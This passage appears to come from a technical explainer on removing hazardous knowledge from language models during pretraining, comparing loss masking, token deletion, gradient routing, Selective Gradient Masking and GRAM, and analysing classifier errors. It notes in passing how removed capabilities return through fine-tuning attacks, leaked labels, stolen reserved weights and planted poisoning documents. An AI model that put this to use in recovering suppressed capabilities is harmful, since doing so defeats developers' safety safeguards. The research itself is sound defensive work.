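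A model doesn't store everything it reads. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on records whose target answers contained a secret code. When the input also contained the code, the models learned to copy it and couldn't recall it once it was removed from the input, even after many repetitions. Models trained with the code hidden from the input had to store it, and they could become reliable at recalling it.

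By the same reasoning, the model should learn little about a masked fact when later text merely repeats it, because it can copy the fact from the context. It learns more when it has to understand the fact to predict what follows. Deletion could be slightly worse than masking if a classifier deletes the first mention of a fact but misses the second. The model then can't copy the second mention from the first, so training pushes it more strongly to memorise the fact.

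### Labelling the medical tokens

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closest subject to retain. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but left out psychology, mental illness, pregnancy and public health.

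The final token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the corpus's documents. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the flagged documents therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still left medical phrases in the rest of the corpus.

People rarely label text word by word, so the researchers generated token labels from the internal features of another model, Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that supplied the tags in *Steerable by Design*, and proceeded as follows:

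1. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and another judged whether the description was medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical ones.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their average).
3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed.

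The third step lets the label cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where "insert" alone isn't medical.

Running Gemma over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It combined one model that reads left to right with another that reads right to left, because the words on either side of a word like "virus" can show whether it refers to medicine or computing. They pretrained both models on a mixture that was half medical papers. The final classifier had 224 million weights and an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the bigger general-purpose model used in the *Deep Ignorance* filter.

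These labels identify text about medicine, which may differ from the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some passages that improve a model's medical ability may contain no medical words, so neither masking nor deletion would affect them.

### Token filtering against document filtering

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering did, so it could preserve more of the neighbouring subject.

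The difference in slowdown was much larger. At 1.8 billion weights, deletion produced a slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text, against about 30 for document filtering. The exact figure for deletion is somewhat uncertain because the researchers probably had to extend their fitted curve to calculate it. Computation in these runs grew roughly with the square of model size, so an unfiltered model that predicted medical text as well as the deletion model would have about 22 million weights, fewer than any model in the main comparison.

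Measuring loss on medical text also favours both token methods, because they work by not training the model to predict medical words. A model could have a high loss on this text and still understand a good deal of medicine. The researchers therefore tested their largest models on questions, after further training on general question-answering or chat data.

On two sets of medical exam questions, all the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on one of these sets and on the medical part of MMLU. It slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The gap between the methods looks much smaller here than 7,000 against 30, partly because a model already near chance can't score much lower.

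Written answers to common health questions separated the methods better. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, token filtering made answers 10 to 20 times less correct and three to four times less relevant and coherent than the unfiltered model's (the paper gives both ends of each range). Document filtering had a weaker effect. The models' answers on how adults get botulism illustrate the difference:

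| Training data | Cause of botulism in the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Food contaminated with *Clostridium botulinum* (correct) |
| Document filtering | Bad food, but with the wrong bacteria, and toxins from fungi |
| Loss masking | Bullying, peer pressure and social media |
| Token deletion | Cell division |

The model trained with deletion also treated a question about telling a cold from Covid as one about temperature, answering that "a cold is characterized by a lack of heat". It had evidently learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one. These are single answers, so they are poor evidence for ranking masking against deletion. The researchers' fine-tuning attacks provide better evidence. Models trained with masking regained medical ability with less training than those trained with deletion, as expected from the leak.

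Token filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million weights, starting loss masking 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective than masking from the beginning.

### A second comparison

*DETER* separately compares deletion with document filtering, again using medicine and biology. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, and deletion removed 15% (20% for the largest model). The researchers measured how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to test questions. The ratio in the table is the medical increase divided by the biology increase, so a higher ratio means more selective damage.

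| Model size (weights) | Document filtering: medicine, biology | Ratio | Token deletion: medicine, biology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39, +0.49 | 2.8 | +2.39, +0.80 | 3.0 |
| 224 million | +1.24, +0.30 | 4.1 | +2.47, +0.61 | 4.0 |
| 521 million | +1.37, +0.40 | 3.4 | +2.61, +0.72 | 3.6 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27, +0.44 | 2.9 | +3.04, +1.01 | 3.0 |

Deletion roughly doubled the damage to both medicine and biology, so on this measure it was stronger but not noticeably more selective. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, which compared the two methods at equal medical loss. Here, the document filter was tested at only one setting for each size, and a filter strict enough to match deletion's effect on medicine might have damaged biology more than deletion did. Both sets of experiments therefore show that deletion is stronger, but the evidence that it is more selective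 comes mainly from the first.

### Using the mask to keep knowledge

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, use the same mask for the opposite purpose. They want a model to recognise abuse without writing it, so they rely on what the model still learns from masked text. Their method, Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate (SLUNG), has two versions. One applies no loss to flagged tokens. The other uses unlikelihood training, which applies a loss of −log(1 − p) to a flagged token that the model gives probability p.

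The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text from its corpus, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens of toxic Reddit discussions mixed in. A classifier scored each Reddit sentence. The masked version excluded every Reddit sentence from the loss except the clearly harmless ones, which made up 97 million of the 212 million tokens. For comparison, they trained one model on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss and another on only the harmless sentences.

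The researchers measured toxic output with 2,000 prompts that tend to provoke it. To measure understanding, they trained a linear probe on each model's last layer to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The model trained normally on everything produced far more toxic text than the others. Both SLUNG models avoided most of that increase, yet the probe worked better on them than on the normally trained model. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement came from including the toxic ones, and the improvement remained after instruction tuning.

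When the researchers increased the amount of toxic text, the masked model became better at recognising toxicity, while its toxic output rose much less than the normally trained model's. Unlike masking, the unlikelihood version made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text.

The second experiment makes it easier to see what passes through the mask. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo on statements about invented authors and flagged only the authors' names. They then asked questions that mentioned an author by name:

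| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers | Partly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked names | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often repeated the name from the question. The masked model rarely wrote a name, but it had learned what each name referred to and kept most of the gain in correct answers. During training, it had read each name and learned to predict the facts that followed, the same process that links "one seat is left" to "double".

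Developers can also mask the loss on a tag alone. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a tag before hazardous sentences and masked only the tag, so their model still trained on all the hazardous content. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that masking such a tag made a model much safer after later fine-tuning on risky advice, though the researchers don't know why. Masked tokens in a training recipe therefore don't show that the developer meant to remove knowledge.

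### What decides the result

Whether masking removes knowledge depends mostly on the unflagged text that follows. In the medical experiment, the classifier flagged whole phrases throughout the corpus, including most of the words that required medical knowledge to predict. Predicting the remaining words rarely required understanding the flagged ones. In the experiment with invented authors, the mask covered only the names, so the model was still trained to predict every fact about these authors. If the researchers had masked the facts instead, the model would have had no direct training on them.

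The effect also depends on the kind of knowledge. Recognising an insult takes much less knowledge than writing a convincing one, and it helps a model predict the replies. Diagnosing a disease requires specific facts that may never help the model predict the surrounding text.

Masking is therefore a poor fit for a human-blind model. Almost any text about people shows the consequences of their motives, and a classifier would have to flag those consequences too. Deletion is safer because the model can't read the flagged words, but it can still learn from the gaps and the text around them. For example, "Tell a nervous customer that ■ ■ ■ ■ and he will pay double" still implies that there is a trick.

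A developer could estimate the leak before training by running an existing, unfiltered model over a sample of the corpus twice, once with the flagged tokens visible and once with placeholders:

leak = Σ over unflagged tokens of (loss with placeholders − loss with flagged tokens visible)

If the existing model gives "double" a probability of 0.20 when it can read the flagged words and 0.05 when it can't, that word adds 1.39 to the total. A total near zero would mean that the flagged text hardly helps to predict anything else, so masking should work about as well as deletion. A large total would favour deletion, or a classifier that flags more of the surrounding text. (The placeholders would be unfamiliar to the existing model and might raise the loss on their own, so the developer would first need to train it briefly on text that contains them.)

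## Confining flagged knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing uses the whole training signal, whereas masking and deletion withhold part of it. Flagged text can change only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later removes. Like tagging, the method relies on labels, but the training program uses them to decide which weights to update, and the model never sees them.

The ferry model from the discussion of tagged knowledge shows the difference. It kept departure times in a fact store, F. Suppose it also has a reserved store, R, and uses both for all text:

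score(word) = F(subject, word) + R(subject, word)

As before, ordinary training splits each departure time equally between the two tables, so a model that gives the right time with 99% probability still gives it with 77% probability after the developer deletes R. If flagged pages can change only R, F learns nothing from them. Deleting R then leaves the model guessing among ten times, with a 10% chance of giving the right one.

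### The first version

In the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, each piece of training text comes with a mask, a set of numbers that control how much of the gradient reaches each part of the network. A value of 1 lets the gradient through and 0 blocks it. At a masked layer, the program computes

output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × detached activation

where an activation is a value the layer has computed, and a detached copy has the same value but passes no gradient back. The output is therefore the same whatever the mask, and the whole network still helps to predict the text. Only the learning changes.

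Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge with a method they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new units to some layers, route flagged text to those units throughout training, and delete the units at the end. A few steps of training on permitted text then repair the damage from the deletion.

That damage can be large. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair and some retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The reserved units held something specific to biology, but the rest of the network also depended on them for other text.

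Ward, Hu and colleagues have since used gradient routing when fine-tuning models with 8 and 32 billion weights (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues reduced this dependence by training the network to work without its reserved weights. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, first reserves some of the weights in every block of the network. A block contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, whose units process each token separately. In their main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each block. Everything else, including the table that turns tokens into numbers, was permanent.

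The training program then treats text according to how sure the classifier is:

| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | All | Reserved only |
| Uncertain | All | All |
| Confidently unflagged | Permanent only, with the reserved weights set to zero | Permanent only |

The training described in the last row prepares the network for the deletion of the reserved weights. The network has to predict some ordinary text without them, so the permanent weights can't come to depend on them completely. When training ends, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

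The new method also blocks gradients at a different point. The original version blocks them at the activations, which changes the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets flagged text update the weights that carry each layer's results back into the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems by computing all the gradients first, then discarding those for the permanent weights. In their comparison, the original version finished training with about the same losses as a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

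### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The researchers tested the method on a model with 254 million weights, trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier and flagged those on biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They treated a random 10% of the other articles as confidently unflagged and the rest as uncertain.

They compared the result with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. All the models trained for the same number of steps. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict each kind of text equally well, as a share of its full training run:

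| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1% | 62% | 94–95% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It also removed more biology than the weak filter, but kept a good deal less medicine and chemistry. The researchers still found its trade-off better, since its loss on biology was higher at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. The trade-off is probably better because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology, which the weak filter leaves in the corpus for the whole network to learn.

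The last column shows a penalty of about 6% on general subjects. Much of this is probably unavoidable, since the permanent weights learn nothing from 3.7% of the text. The filtered models improved instead, because they used the freed computation to train on more general text.

The 1% figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers fitted their estimates to four unfiltered models, the smallest of which used nearly 2% of the largest one's computation. They also had to rely on loss, because models this small do too badly on tests such as WMDP to show a difference. They checked that the higher biology loss was spread across many words rather than caused by a few extreme failures. A second experiment, with military history as the flagged subject, gave similar results.

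Even before the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted biology only as well as an unfiltered model given 15% of the training. The reserved weights were too few to learn the subject properly, so much of the flagged knowledge never entered the network. A looser version, with 256 reserved units per block and some weights shared between both kinds of text, raised the figure to 70%. But it also retained more biology after deletion, at 12% compared with 5% for the weak filter. A developer who wants a capable full version therefore has to accept more biology knowledge in the reduced one.

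### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing also affects related text that nobody has labelled, an effect they call absorption. Without absorption, gradient routing would have little advantage over filtering, because it would work only on text the classifier had caught. In one experiment, they routed the gradients for only the token "California" to one position in the model's internal activations. The tokens that ended up most closely associated with that position included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed.

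One proposed explanation for absorption has three steps. First, routing a limited set of text creates useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then help predict related, unlabelled text. Finally, the lower error on that text weakens the training signal that would lead the rest of the network to learn the same features.

In the ferry model, the gradient on the score of the correct word is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose R has learned from a labelled page that a ferry leaves at nine, so the model gives the correct word a probability of 99%, and the classifier then misses a second page about the same ferry. The first update from the second page is proportional to 0.01, instead of 0.90 without R, so F learns very little from it. But if the missed page is about a ferry that R has never encountered, R does not reduce the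 update, and half of the page's information goes into F. By this reasoning, absorption should work better for general concepts, which recur across many pages, than for isolated facts.

Absorption also requires the reserved weights to take part in predicting unlabelled text. Absorption failed in DEMix, an earlier design that gives each category of text its own module. Only one module is active at a time, so the module for flagged text can't help predict an unlabelled page, and the module for ordinary text has to learn the page alone.

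Shilov and colleagues tested directly for absorption in a model with 64 million weights trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the flagged text. After training, they gave the model new stories without masking and measured the relative gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient divided by the size of the weights it would change. The norm was higher in the reserved weights for Spanish stories and in the permanent weights for English stories. Within the reserved weights, it was also much higher for Spanish than for English.

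This supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that unlabelled Spanish doesn't change the permanent weights. Those weights responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, and they make up about 97% of the heads and units in each block, so a small relative change can be large in total. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Their experiments with deliberately missing labels provide stronger evidence because those experiments measure how much Spanish the model retains after the deletion.

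Absorption can also take in knowledge the developer wants to keep. If routing "California" draws in "Texas", routing biology will probably draw in some medicine. This may partly explain why the Wikipedia model lost more medicine and chemistry than the weak filter removed.

### A separate module for each subject

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues developed, extends the idea to several flagged subjects at once. Each feed-forward layer keeps a large core and gains a small module for every subject. The layer's output is

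output = core(input) + Σ over active modules of module(input)

The developer chooses which modules are active when running the model, so one set of weights can serve users with different permissions. The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text.

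Two probabilities control training:

1. For a batch of flagged text, the core and the matching module are active. The program always updates the module, and in the main experiment it also updated the core half the time.
2. For a batch of general text, the core is active. In a fifth of these batches, the program also switches on and updates a random module, so that the core works equally well with modules on or off.

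Letting flagged text update the core improves the whole model, even though the purpose is to confine flagged knowledge to the removable weights. In a smaller experiment on children's stories about 48 topics, the researchers varied how often flagged text updated the core. They measured the compute ratio, which is the share of its training compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. When flagged text never updated the core, the ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the excluded topics. When it always updated the core, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89.

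With a setting of 30%, GRAM came very close to filtering:

| Method | General stories | Permitted special topic | Excluded topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five training runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, one training run | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

(The ratios for excluded topics are high because children's stories on any topic use much the same language.)

The scores in the last column may agree because two effects cancel out. GRAM's excluded score was well below filtering's when no flagged text reached the core, so the method seems to weaken the model slightly, while leaked knowledge seems to bring the score back up. A short period of retraining on the excluded topics didn't reveal a difference between the two methods either, but equal losses don't prove that GRAM's core contains as little knowledge of those topics as a filtered model.

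Roland and colleagues then compared the methods in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to filtering's at every size, and both methods showed a growing gap on excluded subjects as models got larger. The researchers trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined gradients without reducing the extra emphasis they had placed on flagged text. Their figure for a properly adjusted run is a guess.

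GRAM saves computation by replacing several training runs with one. The 800-million-weight experiment had five capability profiles, one with the core alone and four with a single module added. Filtering needed five runs to produce them, while GRAM needed one, which used the same computation as an ordinary run. The four modules can also be combined in 16 ways, and the model kept its performance on each subject when several modules were active together. GRAM saves no training runs for a developer who wants only one model without the flagged knowledge, because filtering also takes one run.

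A developer can also build removable modules more simply, by training the core on filtered text, freezing it, and then training a small adapter (a set of added weights) on each flagged subject. In the 800-million-weight experiment, this method matched filtering about as well as GRAM did. The core never trains on text that the classifier catches, so adapters are the safer choice for a developer with very good labels. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together and when many labels were missing.

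### What remains in the network

Filtering keeps flagged knowledge out of the model, except for what the classifier missed or the model inferred, while gradient routing leaves it in reserved weights until someone deletes them. A developer who keeps the reserved weights to serve trusted users has to protect them, because anyone who steals the complete set of weights also gets the knowledge. A developer who publishes the model's weights has to delete the reserved ones first, because users could turn them back on if they were only switched off.

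Deleting them may not be enough. In the ferry model, suppose flagged pages always update R and also update F half the time, as in GRAM's main experiment. F then receives a third of the total. If the complete model gives the right departure time 99%, deleting R leaves it at about 52%. That is better than the 77% without routing, but far above a guess. (The example has no absorption from earlier training and no competing uses for F, so it illustrates the risk without predicting its size.)

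Knowledge already in the shared weights is hard to move out. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do this with three already trained mixture-of-experts models. Such models divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer and let text on biological hazards update only those. They trained the original experts on general text, hoping that the hazardous knowledge in them would fade.

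One of the models originally scored 83.4% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing earns 25%. After this training it scored 79.4%, and deleting the new experts lowered that to 64.3%. It therefore kept about two-thirds of its original advantage over guessing, and another model kept more than four-fifths. Jin and colleagues explain that some of the knowledge stayed in the original experts and some in parts of the network that their training didn't change, such as the attention layers. To bring the scores down to between 30% and 34%, they had to add an unlearning step that disrupts the model's internal representation of the topic. Routing from the start of pretraining avoids most of this problem, because the permanent weights have no earlier knowledge of the subject to remove.

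Nobody has shown that confining knowledge to removable weights works in the largest models. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the leading systems. The company also warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Knowledge of people is a likely example. Selective Gradient Masking trains the permanent weights to predict unflagged text without help from the removable ones. If that text includes novels and court judgments, the permanent weights will have to learn about human motives to predict it.

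## How labelling errors affect each method

Every method so far depends on labels from a classifier. Classifiers make mistakes, and the effects depend on how the developer uses the labels. When a classifier misses a document, a model trained on filtered data gains knowledge it would otherwise have lacked. A model trained on tagged data would have learned from the document anyway, so the miss mainly affects its behaviour.

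### One classifier, two methods

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 50,000 are unwanted. The classifier catches 90% of the unwanted documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless | 19,000 | 931,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 64,000 | 936,000 | 1,000,000 |

Filtering deletes every flagged document, including 19,000 harmless ones, and the model still trains on 5,000 unwanted documents that were not flagged. Tagging keeps every document, but it puts the 5,000 missed documents under the good token and the 19,000 harmless ones under the bad token.

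Both methods use the same 936,000 unflagged documents, about 0.53% of which are unwanted. An ideal filtered model and an ideal tagged model given the good token would therefore both produce unwanted documents at that rate. A suggestive prompt would raise the rate equally for both. More training wouldn't lower it, because both models would already be predicting the unflagged documents correctly.

The filtered model has learned from 5,000 unwanted documents and the tagged model from all 50,000. A better classifier that caught 95% of them would reduce the filtered model's total to 2,500 but leave the tagged model's unchanged.

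| Error | Under filtering | Under tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unwanted document | The model learns from a document it should never have seen | The model would have learned from it anyway, but now links it to the good token |
| Wrongly flagged harmless document | The model loses what the document would have taught it | The model learns from it, but links it to the bad token |

A missed document may do more damage to a real tagged model's behaviour than these equal percentages suggest. The tagged model learns how manipulative text works from 45,000 correctly labelled examples, and it learns from the 5,000 mislabelled ones that such text can follow the good token. When it writes manipulative text after the good token, it can use what it learned from all 50,000, while the filtered model has only the 5,000 missed documents to learn from.

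If false alarms are spread evenly over harmless text, they only weaken the link between the tag and harmful text. If the classifier instead flags most pages about haggling in markets, a model trained on the tagged text will rarely write about haggling after the good token, though it still knows about it. Toxicity classifiers that wrongly flag African American English would have the same effect on the model's use of that dialect.

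### How much the missed documents teach

A filter that removes 90% of the unwanted documents can remove much less than 90% of the knowledge in them. If a fact appears in 20 unwanted documents and the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though one copy may not be enough for the model to learn the fact. Misses can also cluster. A classifier might catch nearly all advice on manipulating ferry passengers but overlook advice on manipulating hotel guests, so the model could learn the second subject completely.

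Rathi and Radford measured the effect of random errors in their medical experiment. They took the labels from their best token classifier and flipped each one with a fixed probability r, then trained models with up to 521 million weights at each noise level. The classifier's accuracy, a, was already only 89% when judged against the labels used to train it, so the total error rate was

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

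Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The researchers found that a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective when the rate was low, but mattered less when it was already high. A slight improvement to a good classifier can therefore help filtering more than the same improvement to a poor one.

Random flips also create many false alarms. In the million-document example, flipping 10% of the labels would raise missed documents from 5,000 to 9,000 and false alarms from 19,000 to 110,200. The experiment doesn't separate the two kinds of error or test clustered misses, which are probably common in practice.

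### Missing labels under gradient routing

Shilov and colleagues studied misses in isolation, using the English and Spanish children's stories described earlier. They withheld the labels from a growing share of the Spanish stories. The filter deleted only the labelled Spanish stories, so the filtered model trained on the unlabelled ones as ordinary text. Its loss on Spanish fell quickly once even a few stories got through, which means it was learning the language. The loss fell more slowly with Selective Gradient Masking.

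When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained with Selective Gradient Masking ended with almost the same loss on Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The tradeoff was weaker English performance, which only about matched the filtered model's performance 80% of the way through training.

To put a number on what gets through, the researchers defined leakage:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach a standard model equally well ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

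In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish as well as a standard model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from everything the classifier misses. In the 64-million-weight model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models.

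If the 0.7% figure applied to the million-document example, the 5,000 missed documents would teach the permanent weights only as much as 35 documents normally would. The figure for that example is probably higher, for two reasons. First, deleting weights can make Spanish words so improbable that the loss overstates how much knowledge was removed. The researchers corrected for this in their main comparison but not in the leakage calculation. Second, Spanish is very easy to tell apart from English, which should help the reserved weights absorb unlabelled stories, whereas manipulative advice looks much more like ordinary advice.

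The researchers then varied both kinds of error. Selective Gradient Masking removed more of the model's Spanish ability than filtering at most settings, and its advantage was largest when the classifier flagged 40% to 80% of the Spanish text. Filtering matched it only when the classifier flagged all of the Spanish text. Selective Gradient Masking usually left the model worse at English than filtering did, but the difference shrank as the classifier got worse.

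Roland and colleagues tested missing labels on more realistic text. They removed half the labels from a corpus that included virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, and trained models with 400 million parameters on it. Filtering treated unlabelled text as general text. GRAM used and updated the core and all the modules for unlabelled batches.

| Method, with half the labels missing | Compute ratio on general text | Compute ratio on excluded subjects |
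|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered core | about the same as filtering | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

A model trained on only half of the excluded text predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. GRAM did much better, though the model lost a little general ability. The researchers attribute the improvement to absorption but haven't confirmed it directly. To get good results, they also had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size. They tested the model only with every module removed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the small modules would work for a user permitted to use them.

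Tagging has no equivalent of this experiment. Absorption wouldn't reduce a tagged model's knowledge, because tagging doesn't set aside any weights for the developer to delete.

### Larger corpora and larger models

If the corpus grows tenfold and the classifier stays the same, the number of missed documents also grows tenfold, from 5,000 to 50,000. To keep it at 5,000, the classifier would have to catch 99% of unwanted documents instead of 90%. Shilov and colleagues argue that this matters because of research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a corpus. That research found that the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models grow. But planted documents are written to change a model's behaviour, so it may take more ordinary missed documents to have an effect.

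In experiments so far, by contrast, filtering has become more effective as models grow, despite labelling errors. Rathi and Radford used an imperfect classifier and found this trend in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They warn that it could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Why precision depends on the corpus

Precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually unwanted, depends on how common unwanted text is as well as on the classifier. The table keeps the same error rates as before (a 10% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate) and changes only the share of unwanted documents:

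| Unwanted share of the corpus | Precision | Unwanted share of unflagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 70% | 0.53% |
| 60% | 99% | 13% |

The last row roughly represents filtering for a human-blind model, where most documents might be unwanted. The classifier's precision looks excellent, but 13% of the text that passes the filter is still about people.

A precision figure from a test set can be misleading. In *Deep Ignorance*, the keyword blocklist had a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, before a classifier checked its results. Shilov and colleagues mistakenly report these figures as the classifier's. About 36% of the documents in the test set were unwanted, a far higher share than in a web corpus. The harmless documents were also unusually difficult, because some were web pages that O'Brien and colleagues had included because the blocklist flagged them. Without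 the web pages, precision was 58%.

The blocklist's precision was probably much lower than 44% in the actual corpus. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of documents in the main training phase. Adding the classifier and removing only documents it scored above 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%. If the classifier was right, only about one in nine of the documents that the blocklist removed was unwanted.

Even so, filtering with the blocklist did little harm to general ability, probably because the web has plenty of other harmless text to replace what the blocklist removed. A developer with a small specialist corpus would have less replacement text.

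F1 scores are also hard to compare when classifiers label different units of text. Rathi and Radford used a document classifier with a higher F1 score than their token classifier (0.941 versus 0.894), but filtering by token still worked better, because document filtering keeps or removes a mixed page whole, even when the classifier makes no errors.

### Training a classifier on poor labels

Some categories lack good labels for training a classifier. Rathi and Radford simulated this by giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these coarse labels were only slightly worse at identifying medical tokens. The language models trained on the filtered text were also only slightly worse, though the gap widened with model size.

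In one experiment, a small, weak classifier labelled the text used to train a larger one. The larger classifier became more accurate than the small one when both labelled tokens, but was consistently worse when both labelled whole documents. This is possibly because a token classifier sees the same kind of word in many contexts, so random errors in its labels can cancel out, whereas a document classifier gets only one label per document.

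These results are somewhat encouraging for categories that are hard to label, but medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, which probably makes it easier to label. Weak labels would be much less useful if they missed a whole part of the category, such as every indirect description of a person's motives.

### Setting the threshold

In this table, the middle row is the original example, and the other two show what a stricter and a more lenient threshold might do with the same classifier:

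| Threshold | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents flagged | Unwanted share under the good token | Unwanted share under the bad token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 15,000 | 1,900 | 1.6% | 95% |
| Middle | 5,000 | 19,000 | 0.53% | 70% |
| Strict | 1,000 | 190,000 | 0.13% | 21% |

For filtering, the developer has to decide how many harmless documents are worth losing to remove one more unwanted document. Going from the lenient to the middle threshold costs 1.7 harmless documents for each extra unwanted one. Going from the middle to the strict threshold costs about 43. If the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is

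threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

By this formula, the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues chose would be right if a miss were about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. They chose it without making this calculation, and a classifier's scores are often poor estimates of probability. The formula also treats every miss as equally harmful. The noise experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests that the last few misses matter most, which favours a stricter threshold when the goal is to keep the model ignorant of the flagged material.

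A developer with a lot of computing power can set an even stricter threshold. Rathi and Radford used loss masking at a range of thresholds and found that, as models grew, stricter thresholds gave a better trade-off between medical and other text, although every model lost some general ability. They reason that a very strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make a good filter at sufficient scale. However, they tested this by changing the threshold on their best classifier, so the evidence about bad classifiers is indirect.

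A strict threshold does less damage with tagging than with filtering, because the model still learns from the 190,000 harmless documents that get the bad token. But the threshold must leave enough good-tagged text, with enough variety, to teach the model how to write after the good token. Korbak and colleagues set a very strict threshold in the toxicity task, and the model lost little general ability.

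The thresholds that worked best in the experiments fit this reasoning. In the toxicity task, a sentence received the bad token if it scored above 0.00056, while the filter deleted a document only if its average score was above 0.00078. For personal information, a single detected item marked a sentence as bad, but a document could contain nearly three items per 10,000 characters and still pass the filter. The comparison is loose because one threshold applies to sentences and the other to document averages.

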